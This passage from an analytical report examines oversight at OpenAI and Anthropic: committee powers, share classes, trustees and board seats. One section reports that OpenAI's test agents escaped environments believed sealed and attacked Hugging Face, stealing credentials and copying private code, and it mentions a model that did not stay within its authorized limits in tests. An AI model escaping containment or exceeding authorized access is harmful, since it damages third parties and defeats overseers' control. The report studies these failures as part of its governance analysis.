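The memorandum requires "conflict of interest policies" and three committees of only independent directors, for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policy or confirmed who sits on those committees. Outsiders therefore cannot check when directors must recuse themselves, or whether the chair must do so when the board discusses the technology his own company relies on.

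A US House committee has begun investigating Altman's business dealings. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, to examine them before OpenAI goes public.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. When Nakasone joined the board the next month, Peters wrote in *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board* that he was joining an "Altman-led safety team". The Verge reported that by September Altman had left the committee and OpenAI had made it an independent oversight body. Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If the last three are still members, directors who sit on both boards hold three of the committee's five seats, even with Christiano on it.

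The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and the attorneys general did not allow OpenAI to move it to the company. Its main powers under the memorandum are:

- It oversees and reviews how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models.
- It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- It has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which a contract between the company and the Foundation must guarantee.

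Kolter, the chair, can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives all the information the company's directors get. On paper, this gives him a much better view of the company than the outside directors had in 2023.

The power to halt a release, however, comes late in a model's development. OpenAI trains and tests its models for months before selling them, and employees may use them internally during that time, so a model that can break into computers could do harm before its release. The committee's authority to require "mitigation measures" may also let it stop training or testing. The details are in a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and in the contract with the company, but OpenAI has published neither.

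OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it uses to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, dates from April 2025. It does not mention that OpenAI now consists of two organizations, or that a committee of the Foundation can overrule a decision to release a model.

#### Who does the committee's work?

The committee's members are part-time. Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give away money, and in September it still had no chief executive.

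At Musk's trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research. Taylor answered that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation doesn't need to duplicate the company's laboratories, but a committee with no staff of its own must rely on the people it supervises to identify risks.

The Foundation could change this without the company's consent. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. A lack of staff is therefore that board's choice, and nine of its eleven members also govern the company that would have to provide the staff.

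The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from new models, in July 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* repeats the claim, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The committee has no specialists of its own, so weakening that team would also weaken the committee.

### The committee's record in 2026

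The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its questions and requests for data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back.

He testified under oath about events he knew first-hand, but he was a director of an organization defending itself in court. It is unclear from his account which models the committee delayed, for how long or over what risk. A week's wait for a missing test result and a three-month halt over a dangerous capability would both count as a delay. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything very costly.

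#### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well AI agents could break into computer systems, and ran about 1,200 of them in environments it believed were sealed. The agents found a way to reach one another and the internet, and about 700 joined the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. Not For Private Gain drew the sequence from OpenAI's own reports and from press coverage:

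1. In May a team noticed agents from separate environments exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant.
2. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the test, and advised that stopping it "was not required".
3. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.
4. The agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend in July. OpenAI did not realize that its models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

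Employees made all the publicly known decisions in this sequence. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee had any part in the decision to resume testing. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

If nobody told the committee about the crash on July 4, its part-time directors could not have used their legal powers that week to stop a test they did not know was going wrong. That would show that the information Kolter is entitled to receive does not include the warnings that matter most. If somebody did tell the committee, it had three days to object before testing resumed, which would be worse for its reputation. The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, could not have prevented the attack because the model was unreleased.

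By September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. The news site TechCrunch asked OpenAI what he thought of its approach to safety after them but got no answer, according to a Ukrainian-language account of TechCrunch's report (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the attack, and the memorandum gives his office the right to meet regularly with the Foundation's directors and the company's senior managers.

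#### The pauses and GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training and testing while it tightened security, after concluding that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, confirmed the critical rating on September 1, and began releasing Astra that week.

Not For Private Gain attributes the August pause to the company and mentions no committee decision about it. Executives may have acted on their own, or because they expected the committee to insist on a pause. OpenAI's announcement said "we have determined" that Astra might be that capable, but "we" could mean staff, directors or both.

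According to TechCrunch, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models, so it either approved Astra's release or chose not to stop it. Christiano had no part in this because he joined the following week.

The decision was not routine. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will update the framework before any model reaches a critical level, because the existing version has no safeguards for such a model. OpenAI had not made that update when it rated Astra critical. The committee may have examined the temporary safeguards closely and found them good enough. If so, publishing its reasons could strengthen public confidence.

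Later in September OpenAI shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits, according to Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal. Giving up a planned product because of a test result is the kind of commercial sacrifice the mission-only duty should lead to. It is evidence of the board's power only if the committee made the decision, or if executives made it because they thought the committee would.

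#### A letter from dismissed staff

In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni made a public complaint to the committee, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The three said that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak up or work with outside experts, and that nobody knew any longer what conduct could get them fired.

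OpenAI denied dismissing the researchers for raising safety concerns and said it agreed with their aim of keeping advanced models open to monitoring, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, a Greek-language account of a CNBC report. The letter gives only the employees' side of the dispute, but the committee has a direct interest in finding out who is right. It has no staff of its own, so it depends as heavily as the directors of 2023 did on employees who are not afraid to bring it bad news.

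### Going public

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, a week after Anthropic disclosed its own plans, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). In August, OpenAI's finance chief told employees the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Brockman later said he thought the company, which had put off earlier plans, would be ready to list in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, which relays Reuters in Russian.

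A stock market listing would not automatically weaken the Foundation, because new shareholders could not gain the right to appoint directors however many ordinary shares they bought. As long as the Foundation alone holds that right, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, exempt from some of the stock exchange's rules on board independence. The memorandum would still require a majority of independent directors.

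The listing would make the board's judgments about independence harder to challenge. A shareholder who objected to a contract like the one with Cerebras would have to overcome the presumption that Delaware courts apply in favor of a listed company's independent directors. D'Angelo's shares might be enough to overcome it, but only if the shareholder knew about them.

Public investors would also want assurance that a charity will not hold back a profitable model for reasons they cannot predict, and they might pay more for the shares if the Foundation gave up some of its control. The memorandum does not forbid this, and states that whether to relinquish the Class N shares "is in the control of" the Foundation's board. The attorney general would get 21 days' notice of a change that removed the Foundation's right to appoint directors, and could go to court to argue that the directors had betrayed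 the charity's mission. But the Foundation's board would decide first, and nine of its eleven members would also be directors of the company that stood to gain.

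## How much power does Anthropic's trust have over its board?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic but elect some of its directors. Unlike OpenAI, which put a charity's board above its company, Anthropic left its stockholders in place and gave the trustees a special share that carries this power. Under the terms of the stock-market listing that Anthropic planned for November 2026, the Trust can fill three of the seven board seats on its own. The company's co-founders control the election of three other directors, and the two sides must agree on the seventh. Neither side can therefore fill a majority of the board without the other's cooperation.

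### The 2023 design

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and stockholders in such a company can normally replace directors who give up too much profit. The Trust was meant to limit that power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls it the company's main innovation.

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company amended its certificate of incorporation when it closed its Series C funding in 2023. The amendment created Class T stock, which only the Trust could hold and which let the trustees elect and remove directors. The number of seats they controlled would grow over time and as Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. At the same time, Anthropic created a board seat for Series C and later investors to fill.

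The Trust first used its right to elect a director in 2024, when it chose Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, in early 2026. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong forum user loops (2026), concludes by elimination that the trustees must have chosen him.

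In April 2026 the Trust elected Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. Anthropic announced that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board", well over a year before the deadline. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, quoted the announcement in an online discussion and answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust really elected a majority.

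That majority lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, and by early October the Trust had still not replaced him. The Trust had elected three of the six remaining directors. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have won any three-three split on ordinary business. As far as the certificate shows, the trustees could have restored their majority at any time by electing another director. Trustees who expected a fight with management would probably have filled the seat sooner, though good candidates may have been hard to find.

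### Who the trustees are

Four of the five trustees' seats had occupants in late October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy.
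- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much as the directors of the OpenAI nonprofit did. Anthropic has not announced any vote for stockholders or founders in these elections, though the founders do meet candidates. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, he mentioned his conversations with Dario Amodei and Dario's sister Daniela, the company's president.

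One-year terms make it easy for the trustees to drop a colleague who causes trouble, and the membership has changed a good deal. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, was one of Anthropic's first five trustees. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was no longer a trustee by autumn 2026.

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it designed the Trust to minimize the trustees' "exposure to our financial performance". Press accounts of the prospectus do not mention what the trustees earn. A modest fixed fee would leave them independent of investors, but a large one would give them a reason to avoid quarrels that might cost them their seats.

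Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees, but none of the four has made a career in it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That criticism would be stronger if the trustees decided which models to release. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in its prospectus that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors. Choosing directors well requires good judgment of people, though a trustee who understood the technology would find it easier to tell whether a director was asking the right questions.

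### The seven seats after the listing

Reports of the prospectus differ on how many directors the Trust elects. Reuters saw a draft in September and reported that the Trust would elect four of the seven directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The Associated Press, in an article carried by La Nación, reported that the Trust elects three, other shareholders elect three, and the seventh is chosen under special conditions.

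| Seats | Who fills them | Who can empty them | Directors in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust | The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan |
| 3 | Founder LLC (50.1% of the votes) and Class A stockholders (49.9%) | The same voters | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, and one whom the September draft did not name |
| 1 | The Trust nominates, and the board's nominating committee must consent | Nobody without the committee's consent | Probably the seat that Kreps left |

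The two counts are consistent if the seventh seat is a Class T seat with a condition attached. The filing's wording supports this, because Anthropic wrote that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board, and "generally" allows for an exception. After a close reading of the same filing, thezvi also described the Class T directors as a majority "except one of those seats is trickier". The Associated Press explained the condition in most detail, so its count of three, three and one is the better guide to who controls the board.

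The listing reduces the Trust's power to choose directors. Under the certificate in force in early October, the trustees elected four directors without needing anyone else's approval, at least as loops read it. The listing terms give the nominating committee a veto over one of the four.

Investors lose more. Before the listing, preferred stockholders elected their own director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. None of the seven seats in the new structure belongs to investors alone.

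#### The nominating committee

The nominating committee can veto one of the Trust's choices, and the Associated Press reported that the founders were expected to control it. Daniela Amodei, a founder who also chairs the board, sits on the committee under the exemption for controlled companies. Anthropic qualifies for that exemption because the Trust elects most of its directors, so the company relies on the Trust's power over the board to seat a founder on the committee.

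Only the Trust can nominate the seventh director, and the founders' committee must approve the nominee. The seat will therefore go to someone both sides accept, who may turn out to be the most independent person on the board. If the two sides cannot agree, the seat stays empty and the other six directors can split three to three. If the chief executive's tie-breaking vote survives the listing, the founders would win such a split on ordinary business, and their committee would have little reason to approve a nominee quickly.

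The veto might also not last. Boards usually choose the members of their own committees by majority vote. Once a seventh director takes office, that person and the Trust's three directors could appoint a new nominating committee and end the founders' control of it, unless Anthropic's founding documents fix its membership.

#### The other committees

Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard, and Hastings is the lead independent director. The Trust elected all three. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's committee has no member who is an executive's co-founder or a business customer, but neither of its members has a background in AI safety. OpenAI's committee can halt a model's release. Press accounts of Anthropic's filing do not mention a similar right, so Anthropic's committee may only be able to advise the full board.

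Anthropic told investors that most of its directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which covers a later version of the prospectus.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic separated votes from money by creating five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
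| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

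The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Benjamin Mann, often described as a co-founder too, is not a member.

The founders' votes do not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Together they held about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September, including some options and shares they had yet to receive. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, which it described as about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, of which the founders have about a tenth. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If all seven do so, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Issuing more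 shares to the public does not reduce their percentage of the vote.

If no majority of the founders agrees, Founder LLC must divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favor a board candidate, Founder LLC would cast 60% of its own votes for that candidate, and the public's choice would win. When all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, one side always has a majority. A deadlock becomes more likely if the founders divide among three or more candidates, or if one founder leaves, since the remaining six could split evenly.

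A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". If the LLC has fewer than three founders or successors for 90 days, the Class F share expires, and so do the employees' Class E shares. The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so the trustees should gain influence as founders leave. Once the Class F share expires, the board would also divide into three groups of directors, each serving three-year terms. An outsider who bought up Anthropic's stock would then need at least two annual elections to replace most of the stockholder-elected directors.

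### If the trustees want a new chief executive

Suppose the trustees lose confidence in Dario Amodei while the other founders still support him. The Trust cannot dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It has to act through the board, where four of seven votes make a majority if Anthropic follows Delaware's default rule.

The trustees would start with their own three directors. If one of them refused to vote for dismissal, the trustees could replace that person without asking anyone. This is slower than giving an order, and a respected director who loses a seat for disagreeing can make a public fuss. But in the end the Trust can secure three votes. The result then depends on the seventh director and on whether the Amodeis take part:

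| Seventh director | Do the Amodeis vote? | Votes for and against dismissal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the Trust | Yes | 4–3 | He loses his job |
| Sides with the founders | Yes | 3–4 | He stays |
| Seat empty | Yes | 3–3 | He stays, because a tied motion fails |
| Sides with the founders | No | 3–2 | He loses his job |

The table assumes that the third director whom Founder LLC elects supports Amodei. That director may be an outsider who votes independently, which would give the Trust another possible fourth vote. But Founder LLC could decline to re-elect anyone who voted with the Trust.

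The last row shows how much depends on rules for conflicts of interest. A chief executive has an obvious stake in a vote on his own job, and his sister has a conflict as close family. If both abstained, the Trust's three directors would form a majority of the remaining five. But Delaware's default rules do not force either of them to abstain, and founders who wanted to keep Amodei would have good reason to vote. With the seventh seat empty, directors on the founders' side could also prevent a vote by refusing to attend, since three directors out of seven are too few to hold a meeting.

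If the board dismissed Amodei by four votes to three, the founders would find it hard to reverse the decision through the board. Their 50.1% of the general vote would not let them remove the Trust's directors without cause, and they could not replace the seventh director unless the Trust nominated someone else. Amodei might remain a director, because Founder LLC elects his seat, and he might also keep his vote in Founder LLC if the board had dismissed him for poor judgment and not for "cause".

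The founders could also resign and take much of the staff with them, as Altman's supporters threatened to do at OpenAI in 2023. But founders who quit Anthropic can lose their places in Founder LLC, and if five of the seven left, the Class F share would disappear 90 days later, along with the founders' formal control of the company. Altman and Brockman had no comparable control to lose, since they were already off the board. The trustees would still have to decide whether they were prepared to run Anthropic without the people who built it.

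### If large investors want a safety decision reversed

Suppose Anthropic's board delays a profitable model for six months because of a worrying test result, and large investors want the company to sell it at once.

Amazon and Google cannot vote on the matter with their Class N shares. If they sold the shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares would become voting Class A stock, but all Class A stock together never carries more than 49.9% of the general vote. Even if every Class A stockholder voted the same way, Founder LLC could defeat them by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that Class A stockholders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

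Winning a stockholder vote would not settle the question anyway, because directors and executives decide when to release a model. To reverse the delay, investors would have to change the directors' minds or change the directors:

1. They would first need four founders to agree with them. Founder LLC could then replace any of the three directors whom stockholders elect.
2. Those three would still be one vote short. Investors would need the seventh director or one of the Trust's three to join them.
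3. If nobody did, the trustees would have to replace one of their own directors with someone who favored an early release.

If the founders deadlocked, Founder LLC's votes would follow those of Class A stockholders, and investors could choose the three directors without the founders' consent. Investors would still need a fourth vote from a director whom the Trust had elected or nominated. This is the strongest protection in the design, because a safety decision supported by the Trust's three directors and the seventh director can survive opposition from every founder and investor, provided nobody changes the Trust itself.

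The trust's position is weaker if management makes the decision without a board vote. Investors could then lobby executives privately, and the board's voting rules would not apply. The founders also have their own financial reasons to listen. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported, each founder's stake would be worth about $21 billion. Each would keep roughly $4 billion after giving away 80%, and the charities they support would also gain from a higher share price.

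Amazon and Google also have power as suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's "regardless of actual usage", according to The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes. With three large suppliers, Anthropic can resist any one of them more easily than OpenAI could in 2023, when it depended on Microsoft alone. Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. But it must pay for the computing even if it delays a model's release, so a delay that looks affordable after one month could become a serious financial problem after a year, even if no investor makes a threat.

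### Who can change the Trust

The Trust's right to elect directors is less secure if stockholders can change the rules that protect it. In 2023 Anthropic said that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and described this as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. Critics worried that Amazon and Google might end up with enough stock to do this, or that an activist investor could buy enough shares to get rid of the Trust, replace the management and sell at a profit.

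*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post, added detail from the certificate itself, which its author obtained from Delaware. Changing the certificate's provisions on the Trust required a vote that met a "Transfer Approval Threshold". The author found nothing alarming in the document but thought that all the earlier concerns about the Trust still stood in some form.

The certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 gave other stockholders no way to override the Trust. According to loops, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. Any rule that still let stockholders dissolve the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. It also had not published a voting agreement that seemed to involve the Trust. Loops thought this agreement might oblige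 the trustees to elect directors in certain ways, which could make their choice much less free than it appears.

Thezvi concluded from the filing that, under the listing terms, the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on a few special matters. Much depends on how large a majority of employees the founders need. If half of the Class E votes are enough, popular founders could probably get them in a crisis, given that nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter supporting Altman within three days. If the founders need 80% or 90%, a determined minority of safety researchers could protect the Trust.

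Employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so those who pledge more have more say in a vote on the Trust. This gives less weight to the kind of personal financial stake that helped turn OpenAI's staff against its board. It does not reduce employees' loyalty to the founders, who hired many of them and work beside them.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone with no commitment to its mission, or ceasing to exist. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but only stockholders could enforce them.

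### Stability or weakness?

Anthropic justifies the structure largely by pointing to its founders. In the prospectus, the company described the seven members of Founder LLC as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. The company told investors that the founders' control would hinder takeover bids, unwanted mergers and attempts to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC. It also warned that the interests of the Trust and the founders might differ from those of other stockholders, and that no public company had used this model before.

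On this view, the Trust can be useful even if it would lose a dispute with the founders. Investors are the more likely source of pressure, and the founders and trustees can ignore that pressure when they agree. Neither side can fill the seventh seat alone, so both have a reason to keep talking. When the founders retire, trustees who own no shares will still elect much of the board. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

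The company also points to revenue it has given up. It limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computers for research and safety. Both choices cost it revenue, though saving scarce computing power for its main products was also good business. Anthropic's executives could have made both choices even if the Trust had never existed.

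Critics reply that the Trust should be able to constrain the founders too. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with directors "may not be able to remove a majority". Thezvi expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely. He also thought Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the prospectus. The founders may well be more careful than outside investors would be, but they also believe Anthropic has to stay at the front of the AI race. If they are wrong about what that requires, the Trust cannot reliably overrule them.

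The new terms do answer several of the objections that critics raised after 2023:

- **Investors could abolish the Trust.** Anthropic has largely met this objection for as long as the Class F share lasts. Amazon's and Google's main holdings carry no general votes, and no purchase of Class A stock can outvote Founder LLC. The power to overrule the Trust has passed to founders and employees.
- **The Trust might never get its majority.** It got one in April 2026 and soon lost it to a vacancy. The listing terms guarantee it three seats, and a fourth only with the nominating committee's consent.
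- **Nobody outside can check the rules.** The prospectus sets out the classes of stock and explains who elects which directors, which is a large improvement on a certificate that curious outsiders had to order from Delaware. It is the trust agreement and the voting agreement that would settle how free the trustees are, and loops has asked Anthropic to publish both.
- **The trustees might never use their power.** Anthropic has not answered this objection, and new voting rules could not answer it. The Trust has elected four directors since 2024, but there is no publicly known case of it removing one or forcing management to change course.

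The Trust's choice for the seventh seat will be the first good evidence of how the trustees see their role. A nominee with close ties to the founders would suggest that they see themselves mainly as advisers. If they nominated someone likely to challenge Dario Amodei, the nominating committee would have to decide whether to accept a director who might one day cast the fourth vote against him.

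## Do directors with policy or safety backgrounds oversee better?

Directors who have worked on AI policy or safety are better able than most directors to recognize a dangerous model, and few of them would profit from its release. But OpenAI's experience gives little reason to think they can make a company act on what they know.

The first argument for appointing directors with policy or safety backgrounds is their technical judgment. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a director who studies how AI systems evade supervision might have understood the messages between OpenAI's test agents, if someone had shown them to the director.

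Directors with policy or safety backgrounds also depend less on the industry for their careers. Helen Toner's employer in 2023, Georgetown University, would have lost nothing if OpenAI had delayed a model, whereas Bret Taylor's company builds its product on OpenAI's models. This advantage is smaller for technical safety researchers than for policy scholars, because AI companies employ many safety researchers, and a director who might want such a job later has a reason to avoid making enemies.

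The main argument against directors with policy or safety backgrounds is that policy research does not prepare them to confront a chief executive, line up a successor or calm investors. Ilya Sutskever blamed the rushed dismissal of Sam Altman on a board that was inexperienced "in board matters". But Adam D'Angelo, who also voted for the dismissal, had co-founded Quora in 2009 and still ran it, so the policy directors' lack of business experience cannot fully explain the rush.

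Winning the confidence of staff and investors is a separate problem, as the employees' revolt in 2023 showed. The advisers MacLellan interviewed after the crisis wanted a mixture of backgrounds. Greg Lau expected Taylor and Larry Summers to bring "a sense of order" but thought they needed colleagues who understood AI. Patricia Lenkov wanted more governance experience, along with legal and cybersecurity knowledge. One person can have several of these qualities. Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is a retired general who led US Cyber Command (Fortune, 2025).

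### A seat that came with a grant

Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017 as part of a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he ran. Under the terms in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended mainly on this partnership, not on the research the money would pay for. It thought OpenAI could become extraordinarily important if AI transformed the world within 20 years, and it wanted a close relationship before then.

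OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the larger proposal. It is less clear whether Altman was selling a seat. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, an anonymous commenter described Altman as extending a friendly invitation that Karnofsky was free to decline.

A grant-maker expects no financial return, so it has no reason to push for an early product. It also has little leverage once a richer funder arrives. If Open Philanthropy paid on schedule, its first two installments made up about a fifth of the $97 million that OpenAI raised in donations through 2018. Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was a hundred times the size of one installment.

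Karnofsky planned to be a more active director than most. He expected to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for basic research, analysis of future policy problems, and work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

Karnofsky also had personal ties to OpenAI's staff, which Open Philanthropy disclosed when it announced the grant. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. His housemates could tell him things that management left out of board papers, but he might also have found it hard to judge their work or to side against them in a dispute with Altman. Disclosure let outsiders take the ties into account but could not remove any bias they caused. He resigned in 2021 because of his relationship with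 Daniela.

It is hard to tell whether his four years on the board made OpenAI safer. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". A commenter on the forum warned that what a director has changed is generally difficult to establish. Amodei and Christiano might have pursued alignment research without him. OpenAI created its for-profit arm and its conflict-of-interest rules while he was a director, but outsiders do not know what he argued for when these were discussed.

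### What may a director publish?

Toner joined the board the same autumn that Karnofsky left. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and studied China's AI industry as an affiliate of an Oxford research center, according to Fox Business. In October 2023 CSET, the Georgetown policy center where she worked, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she co-wrote about how governments and companies can make believable promises about AI.

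The paper recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that make the sender pay a price for breaking a promise or failing to carry out a threat. It describes four kinds:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to abandon.
- **Sunk costs** are ones the sender accepts from the start, such as the cost of building test facilities.
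- **Installment costs** fall due later, as when a company agrees to continuing checks on its systems.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. Investing in models that are easier to interpret is one example.

One of the paper's three case studies applied this idea to companies releasing large language models and compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper criticized the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that its release may have started. It praised Anthropic for initially holding back its chatbot, Claude, and said this avoided the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". Anthropic had given up early customers and publicity, so the delay was better evidence of caution than a statement would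 have been.

Altman reportedly told Toner that she had harmed the company. The host of the podcast *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* pointed out that the paper appeared while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection regulator, was investigating the data OpenAI used to build its products. A regulator could quote criticism from one of OpenAI's own directors. Toner reportedly told the board that she had been writing for academics and wished she had phrased parts of the paper better.

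Sutskever, like Altman, objected to the article. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he called it a "strange" thing for Toner to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He voted with her a few weeks after it appeared, so loyalty to Altman is unlikely to explain his view.

What Altman did next is in dispute. The Decoder, relaying The New Yorker, reported that he set directors against one another to force Toner out. Toner said on the podcast that Altman had lied to other directors to get her removed, and that the substance of her paper had nothing to do with the board's later decision. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked about her account. By that account, the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal when the dispute over the paper began, and the dispute gave them another reason to distrust him.

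Toner had a reasonable case for publishing. OpenAI's directors owed their duties to a charity whose mission was to benefit humanity, and an honest comparison of safety practices could help policymakers protect the public. A director of an ordinary company would have trouble explaining how praising a competitor in print served stockholders. Policy researchers also make their careers by publishing. If they had to stop when they joined a board, many good candidates would refuse, and those who accepted would depend more on the company's goodwill.

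But Toner was also one of six people with the power to change OpenAI's practices, and readers could not know whether she was drawing on confidential information. She could have shown the passage to the other directors before publication, or left the comparison to her co-authors. A company can reasonably expect a director to do one of these things and to keep its secrets. Letting the chief executive decide what she may publish would go too far, because it would give him power over someone whose job is to judge him.

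### An AI safety researcher joins the board

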